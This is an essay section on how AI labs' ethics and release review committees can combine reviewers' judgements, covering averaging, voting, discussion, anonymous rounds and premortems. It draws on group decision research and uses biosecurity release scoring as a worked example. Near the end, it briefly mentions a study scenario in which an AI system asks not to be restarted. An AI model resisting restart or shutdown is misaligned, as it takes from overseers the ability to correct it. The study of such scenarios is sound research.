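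The order of the dilemmas even seemed to affect which general principles the philosophers accepted. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012), 62% of those who saw the side-track dilemma first agreed that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who saw the pushing dilemma first. A second study did not replicate this result (the figures were 59% and 62%), but it did replicate the effect of order on judgements about the dilemmas themselves.

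The second study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. It also tested the effect of wording. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts, and participants chose between a programme that would save exactly 200 of them and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when the options described how many would die. For the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

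Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to think about other ways of describing each case and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took almost twice as long, but the wording affected them just as much. Philosophers who said they were experts on this effect did no better. The experts should have known that the figures were meant to be exact, though other participants may have read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make their choices reasonable.

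Answering a made-up dilemma in about a minute is very different from spending weeks on a review, when a reviewer can ask for missing facts. The effect of wording is still relevant, because a committee usually reads a summary someone else wrote. The same committee might decide differently if the summary gave the share of dangerous requests a model answers instead of the share it refuses. Since all the members read the same summary, its wording would probably push most of them in the same direction.

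### Noise, shared bias and values

Suppose five reviewers estimate how many of every 1,000 users will misuse a new image generator, and the true figure turns out to be 60.

Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, such as when one reviewer gives a score of 52 and another gives 71 for no good reason. Hesselberg and colleagues use a classification by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein that divides noise into three types. Some reviewers are always harsher than others (level noise), some are harsher only about certain kinds of project (pattern noise), and the same reviewer may give a different answer on another day (occasion noise).

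Now suppose all five rely on a trial in which the users were the company's own well-behaved staff. Their estimates cluster around 45 because of a shared bias, an error that everyone makes in the same direction. Their agreement may make the reviewers feel confident, even though it comes from relying on the same trial.

Finally, suppose all five know that the figure is 60. Three think the tool's benefits justify that much misuse, and two do not. They disagree about values, and perhaps nobody has made a mistake. The dispute over opt-out consent was also mostly about values, but it was partly about facts, since evidence changed one committee's mind.

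Agreement statistics don't show why reviewers disagree. The mental health experts had principled reasons, but carelessness could have produced the same low reliability. High reliability doesn't prove that reviewers are right, either. As Hesselberg and colleagues point out, it could mean that they are too alike to catch each other's oversights.

### What averaging fixes

How much an average helps depends on whether people's errors are related. Let *s* be the standard deviation of one reviewer's errors, which is a measure of their typical size, and let *r* be the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. If *r* is 0, one reviewer's mistake gives no clue about another's. If it is 1, they all make the same mistake. The variance (the standard deviation squared) of the average of *n* judgements is then

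*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

The formula comes from adding the *n* individual variances, each *s*², to the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances between different reviewers, each *rs*², and dividing the total by *n*². Adding reviewers shrinks the second term, (1 − *r*)/*n*, but doesn't change the first term, *r*.

With *s* = 10, the standard deviation of the average is:

| Number of reviewers | Independent errors (*r* = 0) | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
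|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.5 | 7.1 |

Averaging the scores of five reviewers whose errors are independent cuts the spread by more than half compared with a single reviewer. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five scores cuts it by less than a quarter. Adding more reviewers at that correlation can't reduce a spread of 10 below about 7.1, which two independent reviewers would achieve. Even at a correlation of 0.2, an unlimited number of reviewers is no better than five independent ones. A lab with a 15-member committee should therefore worry more about whether its members think alike than about adding another.

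The formula leaves out any constant bias the reviewers share, because shifting every estimate by the same amount does not change the spread. If all the reviewers tend to guess 15 too low, their average will also tend to be 15 too low. For one reviewer, the bias and the noise together give a typical error (the root mean square) of about 18. Averaging five independent reviewers removes more than half of the noise but reduces the typical error only to about 15.7.

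### What voting fixes, and what counts as right

Committees often have to choose between yes and no, and averaging their judgements does not settle that choice. The classic argument for voting is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to people who vote independently on a question with one right answer, each with the same chance of getting it right. If that chance is above one half, the majority in an odd-numbered group is more likely to be right than any one member, and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If the chance is below one half, the majority is less likely to be right than any one member, and becomes almost certain to be wrong as the group grows.

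If five reviewers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, so the lab would do better to ask one of them.

By the same arithmetic, a vote can magnify a shared bias. If five philosophers chose the gamble as often as those in the wording experiment did, and voted without discussion, a majority would choose it about 19% of the time when the options described lives saved and about 93% of the time when they described deaths. The wording makes a difference of 74 percentage points for the committee, compared with 47 for a single philosopher.

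The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, and an ethical question may not have one. Some parts of a review do. People either will or won't misuse the image generator, and the lab may eventually find out. There may also be a fairly clear answer to whether a project breaks the company's published principles. But there may be no right answer to whether a tool is useful enough to justify 60 misusers in every 1,000.

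Condorcet's jury theorem supports voting only if reviewers are right more than half the time. Philosophers who believe in moral truths can say that one answer is right even if nobody can check it, but then nobody can check whether reviewers meet that condition. Others might define the right answer as the one that well-informed people would reach after careful thought, though such people may still disagree.

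If there is no right answer, a vote can still be a fair way to decide what to do, but the size of the majority is not evidence that the decision is correct. Nine of the 12 ethics committees accepted the opt-out, which shows what British committees will usually tolerate but gives a parent who objects no particular reason to agree.

It would therefore help to ask reviewers two separate questions, how likely a harm is and how much of it they would accept. The lab can average their answers about likelihood, but averaging their answers about what is acceptable would hide any disagreement from whoever makes the decision.

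### Colleagues and outsiders

People who work for the same company can make the same mistakes for several reasons. They read the same internal tests and often the same written assessment. Many have similar training, and the company probably hired them partly because they fitted in. Google DeepMind advertised shares as part of the pay for a reviewer in the United States, so reviewers there may gain when a product succeeds. Reviewers also know which conclusions their managers would prefer. Even honest people can underestimate an inconvenient risk.

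Some experimental evidence suggests that background matters. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 AI engineers build systems to predict people's performance in maths. Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions, and an unrepresentative trial could similarly mislead a whole committee. Errors were also correlated among engineers from the same demographic group, so averaging across groups improved the predictions. But members of a demographically mixed committee can still share an employer, and predicting maths scores is very different from judging a release.

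Under this formula, outsiders could help a lot. If five colleagues' errors have a correlation of 0.5, replacing one colleague with an outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs lowers the standard deviation of the group's average from 7.7 to 6.6. That is a bigger improvement than adding any number of colleagues could bring. Replacing two colleagues with such outsiders lowers it to 5.7. Even one outsider whose errors are typically twice as large as a colleague's would lower it slightly, to 7.5.

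Outsiders do less about a shared bias. If four colleagues guess 15 too low and the outsider has no bias, the average is still 12 too low. In a vote, the outsider simply loses four to one. Their main value may be in knowing something the others do not, which helps only if the committee listens. (Discussion has its own problems. In the NIH experiment, it made reviewers within a panel agree much more, but different panels still did not agree with one another, according to Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*.)

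Non-scientists and outsiders on American ethics boards report mixed experiences. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* cites a study of 28 non-scientists on the NIH's own boards, who said they contributed actively and felt that other members listened. In studies at academic health centres, non-scientists and members from outside the institution felt badly prepared and not respected. A lab will probably get little from a single outsider if it sends them a technical document the night before and expects them to challenge a room of engineers.

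Outsiders can also bring different values, which is a separate reason to include them. A disability campaigner may accept the engineers' estimate of how often a product will fail and still object to who is harmed when it does.

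## Does discussion improve a group's ethical judgement?

Discussion might correct a mistake that every reviewer makes, whereas averaging their scores cannot. If five reviewers have all relied on the same unrepresentative trial, one of them may point out the problem, so that all five can correct their estimates. That is a good reason to hold a meeting rather than collect scores by email. However, reviewers who talk may also copy one another, in which case their five opinions provide little more information than one.

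Whether a discussion has helped depends on what the lab wanted from it. On a factual question, such as how many users will misuse a product, the lab wants an accurate answer. It also needs enough agreement to act and a justification that people outside the group could accept. A discussion can produce any one of these without the others. Agreement is not evidence of accuracy, because a group can agree on a wrong answer.

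### Factual questions

The best evidence for discussion comes from *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), which describes an experiment with 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires. Participants first worked alone on eight general-knowledge questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Then, in groups of five, they had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Finally, they answered all eight again alone.

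The researchers had complete answers from 280 groups, or 1,400 people. The average of the answers agreed on by four groups had about half the error of the average of all 1,400 people's first answers. On the four questions that nobody discussed, the crowd's average improved by less than 3% when people answered again, so a second attempt alone does not explain the difference.

The groups' agreed answers were also more accurate than those from any of the seven rules the researchers tested, such as taking the median or following the most confident member. In a repeat with 100 students, participants said that sharing arguments had contributed most to their agreement, rating it 7.7 out of 10 on average, compared with about 4 for averaging their estimates. One person may remember climbing the tower, for example, and another may know how tall a storey is. The accuracy of the answers suggests that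 at least some participants did reason, though people may like to think they reasoned when they just gave in.

The advantage came from combining several groups' answers. A single group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of five people's separate answers. Discussion made answers more similar within each group but more different between groups. When the researchers averaged across groups, the groups' different errors partly cancelled out. A lab with one review committee doesn't get this benefit because it has no other committee's answers to include in an average.

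### Facts that only one person knows

A lab puts a biologist, a lawyer and a security expert on the same committee because each knows things the others do not. Psychologists call this unshared information, and groups are bad at using it.

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) describes the classic experiment, in which American students were asked to choose the best of three candidates for student president. The students read about the candidates, gave back the descriptions, and met in groups of four to decide. Candidate A was the best, with eight strengths and four weaknesses. B and C each had four strengths and four weaknesses.

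In some groups, every student read everything. In the others, each student read about all four of A's weaknesses but only two of A's eight strengths, with a different two for each student. Together they still knew all eight, so they could have worked out that A was best by sharing what they had read. In some of these groups, the researchers divided the facts about B and C so that everyone's information favoured B. In the rest, half the members had reason to prefer B and half had reason to prefer C.

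| | Members preferring A before discussion | Groups choosing A | Members preferring A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone read everything | 67% | 83% of 18 | 85% |
| A's strengths split up, B looks best to everyone | 25% | 24% of 21 | 20% |
| A's strengths split up, members divided between B and C | 21% | 12% of 17 | 17% |

Discussion increased support for a good choice when every member had all the facts, but for a bad one when the facts were split among them. This happened even though the researchers had told members that their colleagues might have different information. Only seven of the 38 groups with split information chose A, the better choice, and all seven happened to include at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

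Part of the explanation is simple probability. Suppose each member mentions any fact they know with probability *p*, independently of the others. A fact that only one member knows comes up with probability *p*, but a fact that all *n* members know comes up with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 0.3, a group of four has a 76% chance of mentioning a fact that everyone knows and a 30% chance of mentioning a fact that only one member knows. In a committee of 12, the first chance rises to 99% and the second stays at 30%. Adding members therefore makes it more likely that somebody will repeat the main finding of the written assessment, but no more likely that the biologist will mention something only they noticed.

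Stasser and Titus also argue that people mostly bring up facts that support the option they already prefer. Students remembered more of the winning candidate's strengths after the discussion than before it, even though most of them had read about those strengths beforehand. Groups that started out divided did no better, though the researchers had expected them to share information more thoroughly.

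The result has held up well. In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies from 25 years of research and found that groups whose information was split among members were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all knew everything. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what everyone already knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Mentioning a fact is not always enough, because people tend to give less weight to new information that conflicts with what they already prefer.

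Groups may search harder if they believe there is an answer to find. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students discussed a murder mystery. When the important clues were not given to every member, groups that believed they had enough evidence to solve the mystery were better at finding the culprit than groups that believed they could only make a judgement. Ethics and safety cases can also include factual questions, such as whether a safeguard stops a particular kind of misuse. It is easy for a committee to treat the whole case as a matter of opinion, and it may then not look for the missing facts.

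### Groups that start out agreeing

People who work for the same lab may lean the same way before a discussion starts. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) tested what discussion does to like-minded people. They had 63 citizens of Colorado discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups, each drawn from one city, either Boulder, which is mostly liberal, or Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative.

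The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. Views within each group also became more similar, so the final views alone would have looked like an encouraging consensus. The shift is an example of group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to hold a more extreme view after discussion.

One explanation, which Stasser and Titus take from earlier psychologists, is that members of a group that leans one way mostly know arguments for that side. Each member therefore hears some new arguments, most of which support what they already thought. People may also want their colleagues' approval, and stating a slightly stronger version of the common view is a safe way to get it.

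A group's view can become more extreme through discussion and still be sound. Suppose three reviewers each start out thinking a product is as likely as not to cause a certain harm, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that makes them 70% sure it will. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3. If the pieces are independent, together they multiply the odds by (7/3)³, or about 12.7, so the group should be about 93% sure. But if all three read the same test report, they have only one piece of evidence between them and should stay at 70%. So when everyone in a lab gets the same written assessment, a rise in confidence during a meeting is somewhat suspect.

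The Colorado experiment cannot show whether anyone became less accurate, because the discussions were largely about values. The evidence on factual questions is more encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites Becker and colleagues (2019), who found that social influence made politically biased crowds more accurate and less polarised. It also cites Baccini and colleagues (2023), who found that the outcome depends on how strong the bias is, and that small groups were more likely than large ones to reach the truth.

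A group can also move in one direction because one side's arguments are more persuasive. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) studied more than 500 mock juries, made up of over 3,000 citizens, that decided how much a company should pay as punishment. After discussion, the juries' awards were consistently higher than the amount their median member had favoured beforehand. The researchers' explanation is that arguments for a higher award were more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. Discussion also made the awards even less predictable than individual jurors' figures. When jurors rated how severe the punishment should be instead of naming a sum, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones.

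Labs may have an imbalance of this kind too. "A competitor will release this next month anyway" is an easy argument to make in a meeting, and so is "Imagine the headlines if this goes wrong." Which is more persuasive probably depends on the company, and outsiders have no data on it.

### Agreement on moral questions

Discussion can also help people who disagree reach agreement. Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, presented moral scenarios to 3,288 people in Buenos Aires and 582 at a conference in Vancouver. In one, a family is hiding from soldiers, and the parents smother their crying baby so that the soldiers will not find and kill everyone. People rated how acceptable this was from 0 to 10 and how confident they felt. Groups of three then had up to two minutes to agree on a rating or report that they could not. In Buenos Aires,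 each person also gave a second private rating afterwards.

Groups agreed more often when their members' initial ratings were close. They also agreed more often when the people at the extremes were unsure and the person in the middle was confident. That middle person had the most influence on the group's rating. The researchers call such people "confident grays" and think they act as mediators who can explain each side to the other. The private ratings of the people at each extreme later shifted towards the opposite extreme, but only in groups that had reached agreement.

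Across all the debates, the group's average view became more extreme in 41.1%, less extreme in 42.5%, and did not change in the rest. The shifts towards the middle were larger, at about 1.5 points compared with 1.1. Polarisation is therefore not inevitable, and the results probably differ from Colorado's because these groups were not selected for their similar views. Lopsided groups that agreed were less likely to become moderate. For example, if three people start at 0, 9 and 10, their average is 6.3, but the influential person with the middle view is at 9.

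The researchers did not assign people to be confident moderates, so those who were may differ from others in ways that also help groups agree. There was no correct rating, so the study cannot show that the agreed ratings were better. A lab should be careful with compromise on factual questions. If one reviewer thinks a filter blocks instructions for making a weapon and another thinks it does not, a confident colleague who settles on "partly effective" may help them agree without finding out whether the filter works.

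People may underestimate their chances of agreement. In *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions* (Niella and Hodges, 2020), pairs who discussed moral issues face to face reached consensus more often than other participants predicted when they imagined such conversations.

### Panels that agree only with themselves

The NIH experiment on grant applications more closely resembles a lab's review committee, because experts read long documents and heard presentations before deciding. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (*Your comments are meaner than your score*, 2017) recruited 42 experienced reviewers and divided them into four panels. Three reviewers on each panel read an application closely, scored it alone, announced their scores and presented it to the others. After a discussion, the whole panel scored it. Scores ran from 1 (best) to 9.

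The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less agreement than that.

| | Assigned reviewers before discussion | Assigned reviewers after discussion | Whole panel after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within a panel | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Agreement between panels | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

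The experts in each panel converged during discussion, but the panels converged on different scores. One application received an average of 2.0 from the first panel, 2.9 from the second and 5.0 from the third, while the fourth panel ranked it too low to discuss. Anyone who sat in on only one of these meetings would have seen the experts converge and concluded that the process worked.

Videos of the meetings suggest a reason. NIH defines its scores with single words such as "excellent", so each panel had to work out what a 3 or a 4 meant. The researchers counted 71 occasions when someone explained or challenged a score. In one panel, all three assigned reviewers had settled on a 4 when the chair said that the panel had raised serious concerns and that "four is a very high score". All three immediately changed their scores to 5. Another panel's reviewers had started with the same average for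 that application, 3.0, and their average did not change.

The comparison between panels is not very precise, because only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel. Every panel talked about scores, so the videos suggest a plausible cause but don't prove it. Other studies had similar results. Pier and colleagues cite a 2012 Finnish experiment by Fogelholm and colleagues, in which two panels with 30 reviewers in total judged the same 65 applications, and discussion did not make the judgements more reliable. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports similar findings from research on larger panels, although the European reviewers it studied agreed closely both before and after they talked.

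The meetings may also change few outcomes for the effort they take. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10–13% of proposals across the line between funding and rejection. This could be because panel members who have not studied an application rely on those who have. *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) describes panel members' scores as anchored to those the assigned reviewers announce. On a lab's committee, the reviewer who presents the case may well have the same influence.

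### What groups accept that their members do not

Groups may also judge moral questions differently from individuals. In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022), people judged dilemmas in which someone could produce a better overall result by breaking a moral rule, similar to the dilemma of the parents hiding from the soldiers. Small groups that had to agree on an answer approved of breaking the rule more than individuals did. Keshmirian's thesis, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), includes this research and describes one experiment conducted face to face and another online.

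Discussion did not change what group members thought privately. They agreed to a group judgement that they did not necessarily believe, which the researchers take as a sign of conformity. People also felt less stressed after answering in a group than after answering alone. They may find a harm easier to accept when they share responsibility for it.

For a lab, this could mean that a committee approves a medical tool that will help thousands of patients and seriously harm a few, although most of its members would have hesitated to approve it alone. Whether that is an improvement depends on one's ethics. Someone who judges actions only by their results may think the committee has overcome a squeamish reluctance, while someone who believes that certain harms are wrong whatever the benefits will think it lacked the courage to refuse. Either way, the unanimous approval would misrepresent what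 the members believe.

A follow-up study, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, offers a less worrying explanation. A person who approves of sacrificing one life to save five might care more than others about the five lives, care less about the rule against killing, or simply be more willing to act. The study used a statistical model to separate these possibilities. Groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals were, but they cared just as much about moral rules and were no more willing to act in general. This fits poorly with the idea that being in a group makes people comfortable with breaking rules. Groups may instead be better at noticing who would benefit.

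Replacing the committee with several AI models would not avoid the problem. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) found a similar shift when six language models were given moral dilemmas in groups rather than alone, though apparently for different reasons.

### Reasons that outsiders could accept

Discussion can be worthwhile even if it doesn't change the decision, because people have to explain their judgements. In one of the NIH panels, a reviewer described an application as fairly average but gave it a 4, and a colleague said it sounded more like a 5. The reviewer listed its strengths and said he would give it a 2 if the applicants fixed the main weakness. "So you're encouraging them with a four, is that it?" she asked, and he agreed. The panel then knew that the score was partly meant to encourage the applicants, which an average of written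 scores would have hidden.

A lab's committee could benefit in the same way. If a reviewer rates a project "medium risk" because a higher rating would upset the project team, a colleague's question might reveal that. The committee could then write down a reason that an outsider can check, such as "We expect some misuse, but the lab can withdraw access within an hour."

However, the reasons a group gives sometimes differ from its members' own. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami's participants agreed to judgements they privately doubted, and people who conform in a meeting will probably also accept the written explanation of the group's decision. None of these experiments asked the people affected by a decision, such as patients or users, whether they found the group's reasons acceptable. The claim that discussion produces better justifications is therefore plausible but largely untested.

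### A committee of colleagues

In most of these experiments, strangers talked for a few minutes about something that did not affect them. But members of a lab's committee know one another, meet regularly and can spend weeks on a case.

Groups seem to use unshared information better when some members know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a murder mystery to solve. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups in which at least two members knew each other did best when each person had unique clues. The strangers tended to combine their existing opinions, while people who knew each other pooled their information. Colleagues may find it easier to bring up information that doesn't fit. Groups of two acquaintances and a stranger also did well, so adding an outsider to an established committee need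 not remove this advantage.

Extra time and written documents should also help. Stasser and Titus's students had to rely on memory, whereas a committee can consult documents during the discussion, ask the biologist for a written opinion and postpone its decision. But extra time will not help if nobody realises that a fact is missing. Colleagues who have worked together for years may also have fewer unshared facts to contribute.

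The findings on polarisation and local standards probably apply to review groups in AI labs, and the effects may be stronger among colleagues with a similar outlook. A standing committee will also develop its own idea of what "high risk" means. This makes its decisions more consistent across projects, but its standard can drift unnoticed because no second committee scores the same cases.

Hierarchy is the biggest difference. Students and strangers at a conference do not decide one another's promotions, and even the NIH reviewers came from different institutions. At Google DeepMind, the chief operating officer co-chairs the council. If one remark from a temporary chair can change three experts' scores, an executive's opinion could easily settle a case before the quieter members have spoken.

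Hardly any of this research involves AI. One scenario in the Vancouver experiment was about a researcher who restarts an AI system after it asks not to be restarted, but the participants were strangers who had two minutes to discuss it, and the scenario has little in common with deciding whether to release a product. No published experiment appears to have given the same AI release to several review committees and compared their forecasts with what happened later. A lab could do this with its past releases by asking two groups of staff who had not worked on a release to estimate its harms, first alone and then after a discussion, and checking both sets of estimates against the complaints and misuse that followed.

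## How should a review meeting handle disagreement?

Committees often have to decide while their members still disagree, and the decision can depend on the rule they use. In an invented example, five reviewers rate how much harm a new biology model could do if the lab released it, from 1 (negligible) to 10 (catastrophic). Their scores are 3, 3, 4, 4 and 9, and the 9 comes from the only biosecurity specialist. The lab holds back any model that scores 5 or more.

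| Decision rule | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| Average | The mean is 4.6 and the median is 4, so the lab releases it |
| Majority vote | Four of the five reviewers scored it below 5, so the lab releases it |
| Consensus | The lab waits until the specialist gives in, the others change their minds, or they all settle on something in between |
| Right to escalate | The specialist sends the case to a more senior person or committee, and the lab waits for an answer |

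Under the first two rules, the specialist's score cannot change the decision. Even a 10 would raise the mean only to 4.8, and the median stays at 4 for any score the specialist gives between 4 and 10. The lab could give the specialist's score extra weight, and counting it one and a half times is enough to bring the mean up to 5 and stop the release. But the decision would then depend on a weight that nobody has a good way of choosing.

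Consensus protects the specialist more, but it also lets the person who knows least about biology veto a decision. The specialist may get tired of arguing, or the group may compromise on a 5 that nobody thinks is right.

A right to escalate seems the best of the four, because one informed person can get a second hearing without being able to block the release forever. But reviewers have to use it sparingly. If each of the five escalates one case in ten, independently of the others, about 41% of cases go to the senior committee. The committee's members may also be keener to launch than anyone in the original meeting.

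None of these rules shows whether the 9 is right. The specialist may have noticed that the model helps with a step that usually defeats amateurs, or may give every biology project a high score. The committee should find out which before it counts any votes.

### Writing before talking

The simplest procedure is for each reviewer to write down a score, the reasons for it and any facts that colleagues may not know, before seeing the others' views. This should stop the first speaker from setting the range for everyone's scores. If an executive opens the meeting by calling the model "a 3 at most", a specialist who has already written down a 9 will at least notice the difference.

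The best reason to bring disagreement into the open comes from Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. They asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. In most groups, as in Stasser and Titus's experiment, members could identify the best candidate only by combining facts that each held separately.

| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
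|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, but all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and at least one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement seems to have helped even when nobody started with the right answer. In that case, groups that disagreed found it 26% of the time, compared with 7% for groups that agreed, though the difference is only just statistically significant. Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit, but their way of creating disagreement had not worked well. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and brought up 71% of the available information, compared with about 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. The members of one group that agreed from the start compared preferences, saw that they matched, and ended the discussion without mentioning any facts.

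The experiment did not test written notes, but notes should bring out disagreements that polite colleagues would otherwise keep to themselves. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn that groups often start negotiating over their members' preferences before they have discussed the evidence, and reading out five scores at the start could easily encourage this. The chair could instead go through the facts and reasons first and reveal the scores later. The main drawback of notes is the time they take, perhaps half an hour for each reviewer. Some people may also find it harder to change their minds once they have written down a position.

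### Separate questions before a verdict

A single severity score mixes several judgements. The four reviewers who gave the biology model a 3 or a 4 may agree with the specialist that an attack would be terrible, but think that hardly anyone could carry one out. If so, they disagree only about how many people could do it, and the committee can look for evidence on that.

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a procedure for this, the Mediating Assessments Protocol, in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review). The group divides the decision into separate assessments, makes each one independently of the others, and only then forms an overall judgement. For the biology model, the assessments might cover how much help the model gives beyond what textbooks offer, how many people could manage the remaining steps, how much damage they could do,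 and how quickly the lab could withdraw access.

The procedure is meant to counter first impressions. A reviewer who decides in the first five minutes that a project is harmless will tend to interpret everything afterwards to fit that judgment. Kahneman said in an interview carried by the NZ Herald that one of the procedure's essential purposes is "basically to delay intuition". Reviewers can still use their intuition at the end, when they have more to base it on.

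The evidence comes mostly from hiring. Interviewers who chat freely with candidates and then form a general impression are poor at predicting who will do the job well. Kahneman and colleagues argue that strategic options are like job candidates. The comparison is reasonable, except that a company that hires hundreds of people can learn which questions predict performance, while a lab may release only a few risky biology models and never learn whether anyone misused them.

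Somebody also has to choose the questions, and the last one should always be what the list has left out. If the list omits what happens when a customer retrains the model, for example, the committee may produce four careful assessments and still miss the main danger.

### Anonymous rounds

The Delphi method keeps experts' judgements anonymous so that nobody defers to a senior colleague. The experts answer a question separately, and an organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, ideally with reasons. The experts then revise their answers, and the organiser repeats the process until the answers stop changing much or the group has completed the agreed number of rounds.

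*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) reviewed the experiments on Delphi. Delphi did better than simply combining people's separate answers in 12 studies, did worse in two and tied in two. It beat ordinary discussion groups five times, lost once and tied twice. But it did not consistently beat other structured procedures, so much of the benefit may come from having some structure. Rowe (2001), who co-wrote that review, also warns that laboratory studies use simplified versions of Delphi that differ from one another, and it is uncertain how far their results apply elsewhere.

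A newer version, called IDEA for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", adds a discussion. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* (Marcoci, Vercammen and colleagues, 2022) recommends it to scientific journals. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. The experts see the results, discuss their reasons, and privately estimate again. An organiser then combines the second estimates mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree.

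The ranges could be very useful to a review committee. Suppose the specialist gives the biology model a range of 7 to 10, while the other four reviewers give ranges of about 1 to 8. Such wide ranges suggest that their best guesses of 3 and 4 reflect uncertainty more than confidence that the risk is low. The committee then has a good reason to consult a second specialist, who should score the model before hearing about the first specialist's 9.

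The *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used IDEA on a related subject, emerging issues in bioengineering. Participants proposed issues, scored them anonymously, discussed them and scored them again. The organisers did not seek consensus beyond a shared understanding of the terms. But spotting issues worth watching is easier than deciding whether to release something, because nobody has to act straight away on the issues they identify.

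Marcoci and colleagues helped develop the procedure they recommend, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether it has the same benefits in peer review. They also worry that numerical scores look more precise than they are. Organising the discussion takes time, especially across time zones. If the specialist persuades nobody, the final average will still be 4.6, so the committee should report the individual estimates along with the average.

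In a committee of five, anonymity may not last long anyway. Everyone will know who wrote the paragraph about pathogens.

### Imagining that the project has failed

In a "premortem", people imagine that a project has already failed and explain why. Klein (2007) describes the steps in *Performing a Project Premortem*. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down possible reasons. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until they have heard them all. The project manager then uses the list to improve the plan.

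A premortem is meant to make criticism acceptable: finding faults is the task, so nobody has to seem disloyal for doing it. Klein describes a project to provide software for military planners. A team member who had said nothing during a long first meeting pointed out in the premortem that the software would take hours to run on the laptops people used in the field. The developers already had a faster method but had been reluctant to mention it.

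As Collins points out in *The premortem*, people in a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington who imagined that an event had already happened gave about 30% more reasons for it, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein cites this study but misreads it when he writes that imagining the event has already happened improves people's ability to identify the reasons correctly by 30%.

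Later experiments are more informative. Collins describes one by Gallop and Bischoff in which 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that held a premortem found more risks that a panel of experts considered both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding the problems that people had missed in the real case behind the exercise. Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak. A premortem reduced the students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did.

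Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were already too confident. A premortem can also lead them to blame the wrong things. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports a series of studies with 2,345 people. Participants who imagined failing at something, such as a health goal or a sports prediction, were more likely to blame causes outside their control than those who imagined succeeding, and no more likely to do anything to improve their results. A lab's project team could similarly blame malicious users and unfair journalists without mentioning a test it skipped. The chair should therefore also ask what the lab itself did wrong in the imagined failure.

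A committee does not need a long meeting for a premortem. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott's *Premortem* (2020) found no significant difference in confidence between students who did the exercise alone and those who did it in groups. With only 43 students, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, but reviewers could reasonably add a paragraph on imagined failures to their written notes and use the meeting to discuss the most worrying failures.

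### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

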